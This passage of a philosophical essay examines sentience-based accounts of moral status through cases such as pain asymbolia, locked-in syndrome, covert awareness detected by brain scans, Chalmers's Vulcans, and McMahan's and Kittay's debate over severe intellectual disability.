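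Cases like these suggest that ordinary pain has two parts, a sensation and its unpleasantness. Shepherd and Levy's *Consciousness and Morality* reports that the philosopher Guy Kahane takes suffering to be a combination of pain and a felt dislike of it. On his account, people with asymbolia have the pain without the suffering. The woman with the broken pelvis was in nearly the opposite condition, since she hardly knew what to call her sensations but certainly disliked them.

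This matters for equal consideration of interests. Suppose a woman with asymbolia and her neighbour both have a toothache with a sensation of intensity 6. For him its unpleasantness is also 6, and for her it is 0. If there is only one dose of painkiller, he should have it, because it would do nothing for her. Her moral status has not changed, any more than it would if her tooth had stopped aching. She may still have the stronger claim to see a dentist, since she will probably not protect the tooth.

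In *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015), the philosopher Colin Klein argued instead that these patients have lost a general ability to care about their bodies, which would explain why some of them also fail to react to threats. If he is right, they have lost more than their dislike of pain, but not all ability to care. Someone who doesn't care about a burn on her hand might care very much whether her son visits on Sunday. The evidence here is thin, because the tests mostly used pinches, pricks and threatening gestures, which show little about whether a patient can be lonely or amused.

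### Emotion after a spinal cord injury

In the 1880s the American psychologist William James proposed that an emotion is the feeling of changes in the body. On his theory, fear consists of feeling your heart pound and your muscles tense. A spinal cord injury blocks much of the feeling from the body below the injury. If James was right, such an injury should also weaken emotion, and an injury in the neck should weaken it more than one in the lower back.

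George Hohmann, a psychologist who was himself paralysed, studied how spinal cord injuries affect emotion in *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings* (1966). He interviewed 25 men with such injuries, divided them into five groups by the height of the injury, and asked them to compare their emotions before and after it. The men reported less fear, anger and sexual excitement than before, and those with the highest injuries generally reported the greatest loss. One said he still shouted and swore at an injustice, but that it was now "a mental kind of anger". But many of the men said they had become more sentimental and wept more easily.

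Later studies mostly did not find the same loss. In *Autonomic Arousal Feedback and Emotional Experience* (1988), Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher compared people with spinal cord injuries to wheelchair users without such injuries and to people who did not use wheelchairs. All three groups reported intense emotions, and some people with spinal cord injuries said that certain emotions had grown stronger since the injury. Some evidence suggested that people with the least bodily feedback felt negative emotions less strongly.

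Bob Bermond and colleagues asked 37 people with spinal cord injuries to rate experiences of fear and anger from before and after the injury, with separate ratings for the feeling and the bodily disturbance (*Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, 1991). Most reported feelings at least as intense as before, as did most of those with the greatest loss of sensation.

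All three studies were small and relied on people's memories of how they used to feel. Hohmann's men may have felt less anger because they were older, or they may have learned to hide it while living in hospital. But his results and the later ones may both be partly right, because a racing heart adds something to fear, yet people can be afraid without feeling their heart race. After a spinal cord injury, the brain still receives signals from the face, hormones in the blood and some nerves from the internal organs, so none of these people had lost all feedback from the body.

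In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies adapts an example from the philosopher Fred Feldman. An injured motorcyclist has taken an anaesthetic that removes all bodily sensation, but he is still pleased to have survived the crash. Smithies concludes that pleasure does not have to be a bodily sensation. If that is right, someone who lost all feeling in the body could still be pleased, disappointed or bored.

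### What a view based on suffering says about them

Cameron easily meets Singer's criterion because it counts enjoyment as well as suffering. Someone who took Bentham's question about suffering as a complete test might think she barely passes it.

The children without pain can still suffer from fear, shame or loneliness, and they may have more to worry about than other children, since a broken bone can go unnoticed for weeks. If only physical pain counted, there would be nothing wrong with paying the boy in Pakistan to put a knife through his arm. A sentientist can say that the audience helped him injure himself for their own entertainment, and that his injuries could make the rest of his life worse whether or not they hurt. His early death also deprived him of everything he would have enjoyed.

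This is a problem only for theories that make moral status depend on the amount of valenced experience. Suppose an ordinary person's well-being can run from −100 to +100 and Cameron's from −20 to +100. Her range is 120 and the ordinary person's is 200, so if status were proportional to range, she would have 0.6 of an ordinary person's status. If status were proportional only to the capacity to suffer, she would have 0.2. The figures are invented, but any figures that reflected her condition would give her a lower status because she could not be very unhappy.

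That result is hard to accept. If Cameron's well-being is usually about 60 and her neighbour's about 30, ten more years are worth 600 to her and 300 to him, so she has twice as much to lose by dying. It would be odd to say that her life is better than his and that she matters less because of it. A sentientist can avoid this result by adopting the presence rule or a threshold that she easily passes.

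On any plausible sentientist view, therefore, a person who loses one kind of bad feeling, or even most kinds, still has moral status. Only losing all good and bad feeling would put that status in doubt.

### Vulcans

Chalmers invented philosophical Vulcans, a more extreme version of the unemotional aliens of *Star Trek*, to test that possibility. They consciously see, hear, think and act, but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or distress. They can still have projects, such as advancing science or helping their families, because they judge these things to be important. Chalmers knows of no human being like this. He says that Cameron, who has little negative feeling, comes close to meeting half of the definition but has plenty of positive feeling. Anhedonia, a symptom of depression that reduces the ability to feel pleasure, is also only a partial case.

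Vulcans have moral status according to consciousness sentientism, because they have experiences, but not according to affective sentientism, because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, calls these views broad and narrow, names that Chalmers also used in early talks but came to find opaque.

Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, and that killing one is about as bad as killing a human. He also gives an argument that does not rely only on this reaction. He imagines people whose feelings are extremely faint, ranging from −1 to +1 where most people's range from −100 to +100. If they matter as much as everyone else, it is puzzling how the small step from 1 to 0 could remove moral status altogether. If they matter only a hundredth as much, then real people with a narrow emotional range matter less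 than people with a wider one, which Chalmers also finds monstrous.

A narrow sentientist can reply that the step from 1 to 0 differs from the step from 2 to 1, because someone at 1 still has something to gain or lose, however little, while someone at 0 has nothing. Defenders of the presence rule answer the charge of arbitrariness in the same way. The reply is consistent, but it assumes that only feeling gives a being something to lose, and the Vulcan example gives reason to doubt that.

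### Whether anything can matter to a being without feeling

Smithies defends the narrow view, and begins by explaining why killing Vulcans could seem monstrous even if they have no moral status. Smithies argues that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest to save an hour's drive, although a rainforest has no moral status of its own. It matters because of what it means to beings that do. Chalmers answers that killing a Vulcan still seems about as bad as killing a human, even if we stipulate that its death will never affect anyone else. Smithies suspects that people who have this reaction are picturing a human with a calm manner.

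Smithies therefore asks what could be good or bad for a being that feels nothing about anything. He imagines the Blob, a creature that drifts along the bottom of the ocean. It sees red things and thinks "That is red", but does not care whether they are there or whether it goes on living. It is hard to see how anyone could do the Blob a favour. Smithies explains this with the philosopher Peter Railton's resonance constraint, the principle that what is good for someone must connect with something that person would find attractive. On Smithies's version, a being has well-being only if it has desires or similar attitudes that give it reasons to act.

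Vulcans seem to meet that condition, since they want to advance science. Smithies denies that they really want this, and uses an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn to show why. A man has a tendency to turn on any radio he sees. He doesn't want music or news, and he takes no pleasure in turning the radios on. His tendency explains what he does but gives him no reason to do it. Smithies thinks a real desire also requires a disposition to feel pleasure at the thought of the result. If so, Vulcans have no more reason to pursue science than the man has to turn on radios, and nothing is good or bad for them.

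Chalmers replies that Vulcans differ from the radio man because they judge their goals to be worthwhile. He adds that neuroscientists distinguish wanting from liking and think that each can occur without the other. This seems true of much of ordinary life, since people have reasons to renew their passports and sort their recycling, and they do so without expecting pleasure. Smithies can say that those reasons ultimately depend on something people do enjoy, such as a holiday. He also argues that judging something worthwhile can't give a person reasons they don't already have. But some judgments have to be basic, or no one could ever be justified in believing anything, and it is not obvious why judgments of value can't be among them.

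Luke Roelofs takes a position between these two. Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, sets out the argument in three premises.

1. A being has moral status if and only if it has morally significant interests.
2. A being's interests must be able to motivate it.
3. The kind of motivation involved in having interests requires phenomenal consciousness.

Roelofs concludes that a being has moral status if and only if it can have conscious states that motivate it. Vulcans qualify, and the Blob does not. Shepherd objects to the third premise, asking why motivation should need consciousness if it does not need pleasure or pain. A being with no experience might form plans and pursue them. This challenges Roelofs from the opposite side to Smithies, since a view that counts goals without feeling may end up counting beings that have goals but no experience.

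### Constanze

Van der Deijl imagines Constanze, who is conscious but whose illness keeps her well-being at a neutral level. She is easier to judge than a Vulcan because she is a person who is ill.

If Constanze's consciousness is itself good for her, something bad in her experience must cancel the good. Suppose being conscious is worth +5 to her and a constant dull discomfort is worth −5. Her total is 0, so she has no moral status on the view that status comes from the value of consciousness. Van der Deijl adds a second character, Peaks, who has both wonderful and horrendous experiences. If consciousness is worth +5 to Peaks, the wonderful experiences +45 and the horrendous ones −50, the total is also 0. The view therefore implies that Peaks has no moral status either, which is very hard to believe.

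A defender might say it is enough that something in a life was good or bad, whatever the total. Van der Deijl answers that Constanze could have had her condition from birth, and we would have just as much reason to cure her. The defender has a better reply than he allows, because if consciousness is a good, even a Constanze born ill has one good and one bad thing in her life, and only adding the two together excludes her. A Constanze who feels nothing good or bad is a harder case for the defender, if consciousness alone is worth nothing to her.

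The view that moral status comes from the capacity for welfare either excludes Constanze or includes a frozen embryo. Van der Deijl traces this to the fact that a being either has moral status or lacks it, whereas capacities can be more or less remote. A silent English speaker can speak English now, but has only a remote capacity to speak Mandarin, which would take years of study. Constanze and the embryo both have a capacity for pleasure only in this remote sense.

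A defender could say that a being has moral status if it is conscious now and could come to feel good or bad. That includes Constanze and excludes the embryo. But "could" is still vague. If surgeons might one day give the Blob a capacity for pleasure, it would qualify too, and so perhaps would any conscious creature, which would make the condition about feeling redundant. To avoid this, the defender has to count only cures for illnesses that removed or prevented the capacity to feel, and that makes Constanze's status depend on what is normal for her species.

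On van der Deijl's own view, Constanze's neutral level of welfare is like an empty bank account, while a stone has no account. He supports this with a choice between two projects. One would make an unconscious robot conscious and give it a mostly pleasant life. The other would give an equally pleasant life to a conscious being that has so far felt nothing good or bad. He thinks choosing the robot would be unfair to the conscious being, since there is already someone there to benefit. Smithies would say that being conscious is not enough to have a level of welfare, because nothing matters to the Blob.

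The table compares what each view implies about a Constanze who feels nothing good or bad, a Vulcan with goals and the Blob.

| Why a being has moral status | Constanze | Vulcan | Blob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its consciousness is good for it | Yes, if consciousness alone is a good | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| It can feel good or bad now | No | No | No |
| It is conscious and a cure could restore feeling | Yes | No | No |
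| It has conscious motives | Only if she still has goals | Yes | No |
| It is conscious, or has a level of welfare | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Smithies's view could fall in the second row or the third, depending on what he means by a capacity. He says depression and anhedonia reduce the capacity for pleasure without removing it, and he describes Blobs as incapable by constitution. He could therefore say that Constanze's illness blocks a capacity she still has, much as a general anaesthetic does. This is less convincing if the illness has destroyed the parts of the brain that produce feeling. He would then have to say that nobody can wrong her, even though she knows who she is and can ask for help.

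Roelofs's view gives a better result if Constanze still wants to finish her book or see her sister. If the illness has also taken away all her motives, this view excludes her too, unless a curable loss does not count. The broad view and the welfare level view include her in either case, but they also include the Blob. That seems acceptable, because giving a little consideration to a creature that may have nothing at stake does little harm, while excluding a sick person who can think would be a terrible mistake.

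Van der Deijl's argument supports only basic moral status for Constanze, so it leaves open whether she has full moral status. Chalmers tentatively suggests that any kind of consciousness brings partial moral status and that conscious thought brings full moral status. On that view Constanze has full status, and the Blob might too if it really thinks. Chalmers expects that full status may need further conditions, because some animals may turn out to think consciously. If those conditions include a sense of one's life as a continuing story, as DeGrazia and Millum propose for strong rights, Constanze meets that condition and the Blob probably does not.

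## Intact minds that others cannot detect

Constanze can ask for help, but some people whose minds are as intact as the bus driver's cannot speak, sign or move. Those around them may conclude that they are not conscious and so cannot be harmed. A sentientist would say that these people have moral status, but this does them little good if nobody knows that they can feel. For centuries, English law had a rule based on a mistake of this kind.

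### The law on people born deaf and blind

In the first volume of *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), the jurist William Blackstone described how the law treated an "idiot", its term for someone who had had no understanding since birth. A jury of twelve decided whether a man was one. If so, the king took custody of him and his lands, kept the profits, paid for his necessities and passed the lands to his heirs when he died. But the law assumed that someone who lost his reason later in life might recover, so the king had to hold the profits in trust for him.

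Juries rarely found a man to be an idiot. A man with "any glimmering of reason", enough to tell people his age or who his parents were, was not one. But Blackstone wrote that the law put anyone born deaf, dumb and blind in the same position as an idiot, because such a person lacked "those senses which furnish the human mind with ideas".

This explanation resembles the theory of the English philosopher John Locke, who held in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that the mind begins like a blank sheet of paper and that experience supplies everything it thinks about. On this view, someone who could neither see nor hear would have very little to think about. But the rule was older than Locke. Blackstone's authorities for it were Edward Coke, who died when Locke was a small child, and *Fleta*, a law book from about 1290. The rule may have arisen because nobody could talk to these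 people, and the theory may only have given it a respectable justification.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if Locke was right, because he counted touch, taste and smell as sources of ideas, along with the mind's awareness of its own workings. The test for reason was also unfair to anyone who had never learned a language. A child might recognise her mother by touch and smell but be unable to tell a jury who her mother was.

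Everyday English encouraged the same confusion. *Blind*, an article in the 1778 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, notes that people also used the word for mental darkness, often implying some moral depravity.

Evidence against the theory soon accumulated. In *Some Account of a Boy Born Blind and Deaf* (1815), the Scottish philosopher Dugald Stewart described a boy who had learned everything he knew of the outside world through touch, taste and smell. Laura Bridgman, an American, lost her sight and hearing to scarlet fever at two. In 1837 Samuel Gridley Howe, who ran a school for the blind in Boston, began to teach her with raised-letter labels fixed to objects such as keys and spoons. She learned to put loose labels on the right objects, then to build the words from separate letters, and finally to spell on her fingers. Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind at 19 months, learned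 words from 1887 through her teacher Anne Sullivan, who spelled them into her hand. Keller graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. In a 1915 article, she argued for letting some severely disabled newborns die.

Bridgman and Keller were not born deaf and blind, so a defender of Blackstone could argue that they might have kept some ideas from infancy. But Marie Heurtin, a French girl born in 1885, was deaf and blind from birth. Nuns began teaching her when she was ten, and she learned to sign and to read Braille.

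The defender might also say that education gave these children their minds. Keller's account offers some support for this. In *The World I Live In* (1908), she described her life before language as "a world that was a no-world", in which she did not know that she existed. But she also said that she felt anger, satisfaction and desire then. An adult's memory of being six is weak evidence about self-awareness, but someone who thinks full moral status requires self-awareness may still worry that an untaught child lacks that status. For a sentientist, the anger and satisfaction were enough to give Keller moral status before Sullivan arrived.

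### Locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are a simpler case, because they usually had ordinary adult lives before it. They are awake and conscious but cannot speak or move their arms and legs. The usual cause is a stroke in the brainstem, which cuts off the brain's commands to the muscles. In the classic form, people can still blink or move their eyes up and down, so they can answer questions by code. Some people recover a little more movement. In the total form, people cannot move even their eyes.

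Such a patient cannot squeeze a doctor's hand when asked. Unless the doctor also asks her to look up, she may appear to be in a vegetative state, in which a person is awake but shows no awareness. José León-Carrión and colleagues surveyed 44 people with the syndrome for *The Locked-in Syndrome: A Syndrome Looking for a Therapy* (2002). Diagnosis had taken about two and a half months on average, and in over half the cases a relative had noticed that the patient was conscious before any doctor did.

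Outsiders who know that the patient is conscious often assume that she is miserable. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) tested this in *A survey on self-assessed well-being* by writing to 168 members of a French patients' association. Of the 91 who replied, 65 gave all the answers the researchers needed. Of those, 47 (72 per cent) counted as happy and 18 (28 per cent) as unhappy.

The scale ran from −5, the worst period of the person's life, to +5, the best period before the syndrome. The researchers classed anyone who scored 0 or above as happy, which is a broad definition. But the typical score was +3 in the happy group and −4 in the unhappy group, so few people were near the cutoff.

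Who answered the survey matters more, because the 47 happy people were only 28 per cent of those invited. If everyone who gave no answer on well-being had been happy, the figure would have been 89 per cent, so the survey cannot establish what most people with the syndrome feel. Patients who skipped the well-being questions reported more pain than those who answered them. Everyone needed a helper to fill in the form, which may have made it harder to complain. About half of the 65 had recovered some speech and 70 per cent some movement of their limbs, so many were no longer in the classic state.

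Even so, 47 people did not find their lives unbearable, though others regard their condition that way. On average they had had the syndrome for longer than the unhappy group, perhaps because people adapt or because unhappy patients die sooner. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes another study, which followed 39 patients from 2007 to 2013. Nearly 75 per cent reported a stable or improved quality of life.

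The patients' views on death are harder to interpret. Only 4 of the 59 who answered wanted euthanasia, but 58 per cent did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, including about half of the happy group. Someone may value her life and still not want to risk waking up with further brain damage. Bruno and colleagues recommended waiting until a patient's well-being had settled, which could take a year, before acting on a request to die.

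Doctors can miss what a patient feels even after they have recognised that she is conscious. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients reported pain. Most of the 25 had not told clinical staff about it, and seven were receiving no treatment. Equal consideration of interests would give their pain full weight, but staff cannot take pain into account if they don't know about it.

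### Finding consciousness with a scanner

Patients who cannot even move their eyes need another way to respond. Owen and his colleagues found one in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006). Their patient was a 23-year-old woman who, according to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, was still in a vegetative state five months after a severe head injury. In a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood, they asked her to spend 30 seconds at a time imagining that she was playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house. Imagining tennis activated an area involved in planning movement, and imagining the walk activated areas involved in finding one's way. Healthy volunteers showed the same patterns.

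Scientists disagree about which brain activity makes a person conscious, but the method relies only on what imagining a tennis match looks like on a scan, which they know fairly well. As Levy and Savulescu (2009), in *Moral significance of phenomenal consciousness*, reconstruct the reasoning, people ordinarily treat one another as conscious because they do complicated things such as following instructions. A patient who follows instructions in a scanner gives the same kind of evidence.

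Critics asked whether the woman's brain might have responded to the word "tennis" automatically. Owen replied that automatic responses to words are brief, while hers lasted the full 30 seconds. Levy and Savulescu thought this reply was incomplete, because some unconscious processes last much longer. In one experiment, volunteers who had unknowingly been prompted to aim for high performance were still more likely to return to a word puzzle after a five-minute break. A Canadian named Ken Parks drove 23 kilometres to the home of his parents-in-law and stabbed them, apparently while unconscious. Levy and Savulescu nevertheless concluded that the evidence favoured consciousness in Owen's patient.

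In *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (2010), Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues tested 54 patients on the imagery tasks. Five could do them, of whom three showed faint signs of awareness at the bedside and two showed none. The researchers then asked one man yes-or-no questions about his life, such as his father's name, and told him to imagine tennis for one answer and his house for the other. He answered five of six correctly and gave no clear response to the sixth. This is hard to explain as an automatic reaction to a word, because he had to understand each question, remember the answer and choose what to imagine.

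Researchers have given this condition many names, including covert consciousness and cognitive motor dissociation. In *Consensus on covert awareness*, Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues (2025) consulted specialists, most of whom preferred the term "covert awareness".

### How many patients are covertly conscious

The largest study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), combined results for 353 adults at six centres. They had been tested with fMRI, with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, or with both. Of the 241 who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) responded to commands on fMRI or EEG.

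| Group at the bedside | Patients | Responded on fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Signs of awareness, but no response to commands | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Visible response to commands or intelligible speech | 112 | 43 (38%) |

Doctors could see that the 112 patients in the last row understood speech or could talk, yet the tests detected nothing in 69 of them. The tests require patients to imagine something for minutes on end, which is much harder than squeezing a hand once. If the tests missed covertly conscious patients at the same rate, the 60 positive results would represent about 156 conscious patients, or 65 per cent of the 241. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the groups had different injuries and the calculation assumes that every positive result was right.

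The 25 per cent figure does not apply to all unresponsive patients. The centres recruited in different ways, and their rates ranged from 2 to 45 per cent. Many patients had survived for months and had access to a specialised hospital. Those who responded were younger and more often had injuries from accidents than from a lack of oxygen.

Some positive results may also be wrong. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, rebuilt ten published EEG methods and ran them on recordings from patients who had received no commands, so any "response" was false. Seven methods gave false positives in fewer than 7 per cent of patients, and the other three in 14, 22 and 23 per cent. Running a test several times raised the false-positive rate, which for one method went from 14 per cent after one run to 63 per cent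 after seven.

The error could be at least partly fixed. The method with the 23 per cent rate had treated overlapping measurements as independent. Correcting this cut the rate to 0.8 per cent in new patients, and the method still detected 93 per cent of sessions in which stroke patients were imagining movements. Gorenshtein and colleagues point out that their results do not show that the original studies' patients were unconscious, and a second team got quite different rates with its own version of two of the methods. Even so, a single positive EEG now looks less conclusive than it did, although a negative result was never conclusive either.

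Newer work aims to let patients respond in real time. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026) describes a study in which unresponsive patients in intensive care raised and lowered the pitch of a beeping tone through EEG electrodes on their scalps. Jan Claassen, who led the study, calls the device only a first step. A patient who can change the tone reliably could in principle answer yes or no.

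Sentientists have a further problem with all these tests, which detect whether someone can understand speech, remember an instruction and keep concentrating, rather than whether she can feel. A patient whose injury has destroyed her understanding of language will fail, though she may be cold, frightened or in pain, while one of Chalmers's Vulcans would pass. In a human patient, a positive result is very good evidence of phenomenal consciousness and fairly good evidence of feeling, because the two normally go together, but a negative result is poor evidence that she feels nothing.

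### How observers judge minds

Psychologists call the tendency to assume that someone with one disability must have others "spread". *An Experimental Study of Disability Spread* (Liesener and Mills, 1999) found that people talked to an adult in a wheelchair somewhat as they would to a child. A shop assistant who speaks to a blind woman's companion instead of to her may be making the same assumption. She can correct him aloud, but a person with locked-in syndrome can't.

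In *More Dead than Dead* (2011), Kurt Gray, Annie Knickman and Daniel Wegner asked people to read about a man called David who recovered from a car crash, died or entered a vegetative state, depending on the version. Readers rated his mental capacities, such as whether he had feelings or could remember events. They attributed less of a mind to the vegetative David than to the dead one. The difference largely disappeared when the story emphasized David's corpse, so readers seem to have pictured the dead David as a spirit and the vegetative David as just a body.

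Readers were wrong to attribute more mind to a dead man than to someone the story described as vegetative, though attributing little mind to the latter was reasonable. But a relative or doctor who thinks of a patient as just a body may not look hard for signs of awareness.

Judgments can also shift in the patient's favour for equally bad reasons. Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Wegner found in *The Harm-Made Mind* (2013) that people attributed more of a mind to a vegetative patient after reading that someone was deliberately harming her. Being harmed does not make a patient more conscious, so readers seem to have inferred that she had a mind from their feeling that she was a victim.

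Schnakers and colleagues report that doctors who do not use sensitive tests misdiagnose nearly 40 per cent of patients with severe brain injuries. Training reduces these errors, but not enough. Ordinary bedside examinations often miss brief or inconsistent signs, such as a gaze that follows a mirror, and standardised tests catch many of these signs without a scanner.

### What gives status and what reveals it

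Suppose that doctors diagnose a woman as vegetative on Monday, and on Tuesday she answers questions in a scanner. Most people would agree that she already had moral status on Monday. Sentience-based accounts imply this, and they also imply that a doctor who set her broken wrist that day without an anaesthetic wronged her, though the doctor was perhaps not to blame.

A patient's moral status rests on her capacity to feel. Squeezing a hand, looking up, speaking and producing a certain pattern on a scan are evidence of that capacity. A paralysed patient can lose almost all of this evidence while her capacity to feel remains intact. Blackstone's rule confused the evidence with the capacity by treating people who could not show their understanding as if they had none.

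Because nobody can observe sentience directly, a sentientist needs a rule for acting under uncertainty as well as a theory of moral status. A critic may object that a ground nobody can observe is useless in a hospital. This objection does not count against sentience in particular, since theories based on reasoning or self-awareness face the same difficulty. They usually face a worse one, because a person must do more to show that she can plan than to show that she is in pain.

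The distinction also limits what a scan can prove about a patient's degree of moral status. Levy and Savulescu argue that phenomenal consciousness gives a patient the kind of moral status people accord to animals, so doctors should relieve her pain and distress. They hold that full moral status requires self-consciousness and mental states that connect over time, which they thought nobody could yet attribute to any vegetative patient. They wrote a year before Monti's patient answered questions about his own past. Someone who knows his father's name, understands how to answer and chooses his answers seems to have much of what they require. A patient who responds only to "imagine tennis" has shown less, but this may be because the test requires so little.

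### Presumption, precaution and rules without tests

Some doctors propose treating every unresponsive patient as conscious. One is Hawkins (2026), a specialist in palliative care for patients with brain injuries and author of *Can she hear me?* In 1994 an American task force declared that patients in a persistent vegetative state could not feel pain. Hawkins thinks misdiagnosis is too common, and knowledge of the brain too limited, for such confidence. She adds that a scan can do harm if families take a negative result as permission to stop treating the patient as a person. She wants staff to talk to patients, play them music and consider painkillers for all of them, whatever the scans show.

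The philosopher Matthew Braddock makes a more general argument, which he calls precautionary personhood. He holds that treating a conscious person as unconscious is a worse mistake than treating an unconscious person as conscious, so people should risk the second mistake. The argument is strong for painkillers. Suppose that leaving a patient in pain reduces her well-being by 100 units, while giving her unnecessary painkillers reduces it by 5, because drowsiness may hide signs of recovery. If there is a 20 per cent chance that she is in pain, withholding the drug has an expected loss of 20 units, so the doctor should give it. Withholding it would be better only if the chance were below about 5 per cent.

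Precaution gives less guidance about life support. If the patient is conscious and could recover, withdrawing it might take away a life she would value. In one study that Hawkins cites, patients with covert responses were over four times as likely as others to be able to manage without a carer for at least eight hours a day a year later. But other evidence suggests that about 60 per cent of such patients do not regain even partial independence, and a conscious patient may be suffering in ways nobody can relieve. Discovering that she is conscious therefore makes both wrongly withdrawing life support and wrongly continuing it more serious mistakes. The family cannot find out from Braddock's argument or a scan which mistake would be worse for her, but they might find out from her earlier wishes, or from her own answers if she can learn to give them.

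Cochrane compares people in temporary comas to sleepers, whose lives remain their own while they are unconscious, and he warns against assuming that unresponsive patients experience nothing. But he accepts that the few who have permanently lost all consciousness have no rights of their own under his theory. Doctors still could not do whatever they liked with these patients, because relatives and the wider society have interests too.

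Fasel's plan to assign legal rights by species would avoid the question of whether a patient is conscious, since the patient need only be human. This would help in court, where a lawyer might otherwise argue that the opposing party is not conscious enough to have rights. Cochrane objects that the rule would also give full rights to a human embryo, which has never experienced anything. A sentientist can keep much of the plan's advantage without basing moral status on species. Nearly every living human being after infancy can feel, so being human is strong evidence of sentience, and a court could presume sentience unless doctors proved that the patient had permanently lost consciousness.

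However, no such rule removes the need to look for signs of feeling. A patient may have full legal rights and still be left in pain because nobody has checked whether she is conscious by asking her to look up.

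## What the argument implies for people with intellectual disabilities

In November 1915 the Chicago surgeon Harry Haiselden chose not to operate on a severely impaired newborn, the Bollinger baby, and let him die. A month later Helen Keller defended Haiselden in *The New Republic*. Keller (1915) argued in *Physicians' Juries For Defective Babies* that life is more than breathing, and that "the possibilities of happiness, intelligence and power" make it sacred. She wanted juries of expert physicians to decide such cases. They would act only where there was no hope of mental development, and would announce their decision while the child was still alive, so that anyone who disagreed could take over the child's care.

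Keller thought the evidence before such a jury would be "exact and scientific". But under the rule Blackstone described, English law had treated people born deaf and blind as if they had no understanding. Keller also wrote that a "mental defective" was almost sure to be a potential criminal, but gave no evidence.

Keller's test counts neither blindness nor deafness against anyone, and she passed it easily herself. In this it agrees with the intact-mind argument, which holds that a mind like a typical adult's is enough for full moral status. But Keller also inferred that a child who will never have such a mind lacks what makes life worth protecting. That does not follow, because someone without such a mind may have full moral status on other grounds.

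The intact-mind argument therefore leaves open the moral status of people whose disability affects the mind. A person can also have one of Keller's three possibilities without the others. A child who never learns to speak may still enjoy music, so someone who cared only about happiness would have had to ask whether the Bollinger baby could enjoy anything, but Keller called him "unthinking" without asking this.

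### McMahan's argument

Few philosophers doubt that people with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities have full moral status, since these people are self-conscious and can act for reasons. The dispute is about a much smaller group, whom McMahan calls the radically cognitively limited. These are human beings whose psychological capacities and potential are no higher than those of animals such as chimpanzees. The term excludes anyone who once had higher capacities, such as a person with dementia.

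The American philosopher Eva Kittay has questioned whether anyone can say with certainty that there are people whose minds are less developed than a chimpanzee's. McMahan replies that a fetus that has just become conscious has no self-consciousness, understands no words and cannot reason about means and ends, while a chimpanzee has each of these abilities to a small degree. A few years later the child surpasses the chimpanzee in all three. The brain develops gradually, and a genetic fault or an injury could stop its development at any stage. If it stopped permanently at seven months of pregnancy, the result would be an adult with a mind less developed than a chimpanzee's.

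His case against equal status has the following structure.

1. Typical adults have a higher status than squirrels because of their higher psychological capacities.
2. Radically cognitively limited people have neither those capacities nor the potential for them.
3. Nothing else about these people justifies a higher status than that of animals with similar minds.
4. Therefore their status is no higher than that of those animals.

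In 2009, McMahan suggested the conclusion only tentatively, writing that it is perhaps easier to justify sacrificing these people for others than sacrificing typical adults. He had been more definite in 2002. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to bring animals and these people closer together mainly by treating animals much better, and only partly by lowering these people's status.

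McMahan also argues that the belief in equal status "may not go as deep as some people suppose". Suppose that typical adults have a well-being level of 70 and radically cognitively limited people have a level of 30. If the two groups were moral equals, anyone who gives priority to the worse off should want to move large resources from the first group to the second, but he knows of nobody who argues for this. The inference is weak, because people have often neglected groups whose equality they sincerely accepted. Most people in rich countries think that children abroad have the same moral status as their neighbours' children, and still give them very little.

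McMahan himself proposes equalising what he calls fortune, which is how well someone is doing compared with what their nature makes possible. If one person's well-being can reach 40 and is now 30, and another's can reach 100 and is now 75, they are equally fortunate. The principle would forbid a society to leave people with severe intellectual disabilities bored or lonely. It would also apply to animals, but McMahan thinks it would mostly require people to leave them alone.

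### Kittay and Carlson

Kittay's objections come partly from experience. In *Equality, Dignity and Disability*, Kittay describes her daughter Sesha, then 33, who cannot speak, walk unaided or look after herself. Sesha is affectionate and sociable, and she loves music and playing in water. Kittay accepts that arguments from reason and choice can establish the equal dignity of most people with physical disabilities. But they leave Sesha out, so Kittay concludes that reason cannot be the basis of dignity.

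McMahan has replied that if no animal can appreciate music, people who do may not count as radically cognitively limited in his sense. He adds that whether enjoying music raises a person's status at all is a separate question. The first point protects his argument from Sesha's case, but it makes it hard to tell whether the argument applies to anyone a doctor or a parent is likely to meet.

One of Kittay's stories is difficult for sentientists in particular. The director of Sesha's residential home saw someone wheeling her from the bathroom to her bedroom in only a towel, along a corridor where male residents and staff might pass. The director thought this offended Sesha's dignity and had a more private room prepared for her. If Sesha might have felt ashamed, sentientists can justify the decision as a sensible precaution, like giving painkillers to an unresponsive patient who may be in pain.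 But Kittay thinks the director was right even if Sesha could not feel shame.

A sentientist who thinks that only feelings matter to well-being could say that such carelessness leads to worse treatment. The director remembered working around 1960 in a state institution where staff marched ten or twelve naked men into a large room and hosed them down. This argument explains why a home should have strict rules, but it makes the wrong to Sesha depend on what might happen later. A sentientist can do better by agreeing with objective-list theorists that some things are good for a person whether or not she notices them. Sesha would still have moral status because she can feel, and privacy could then be good for her even if she doesn't notice it.

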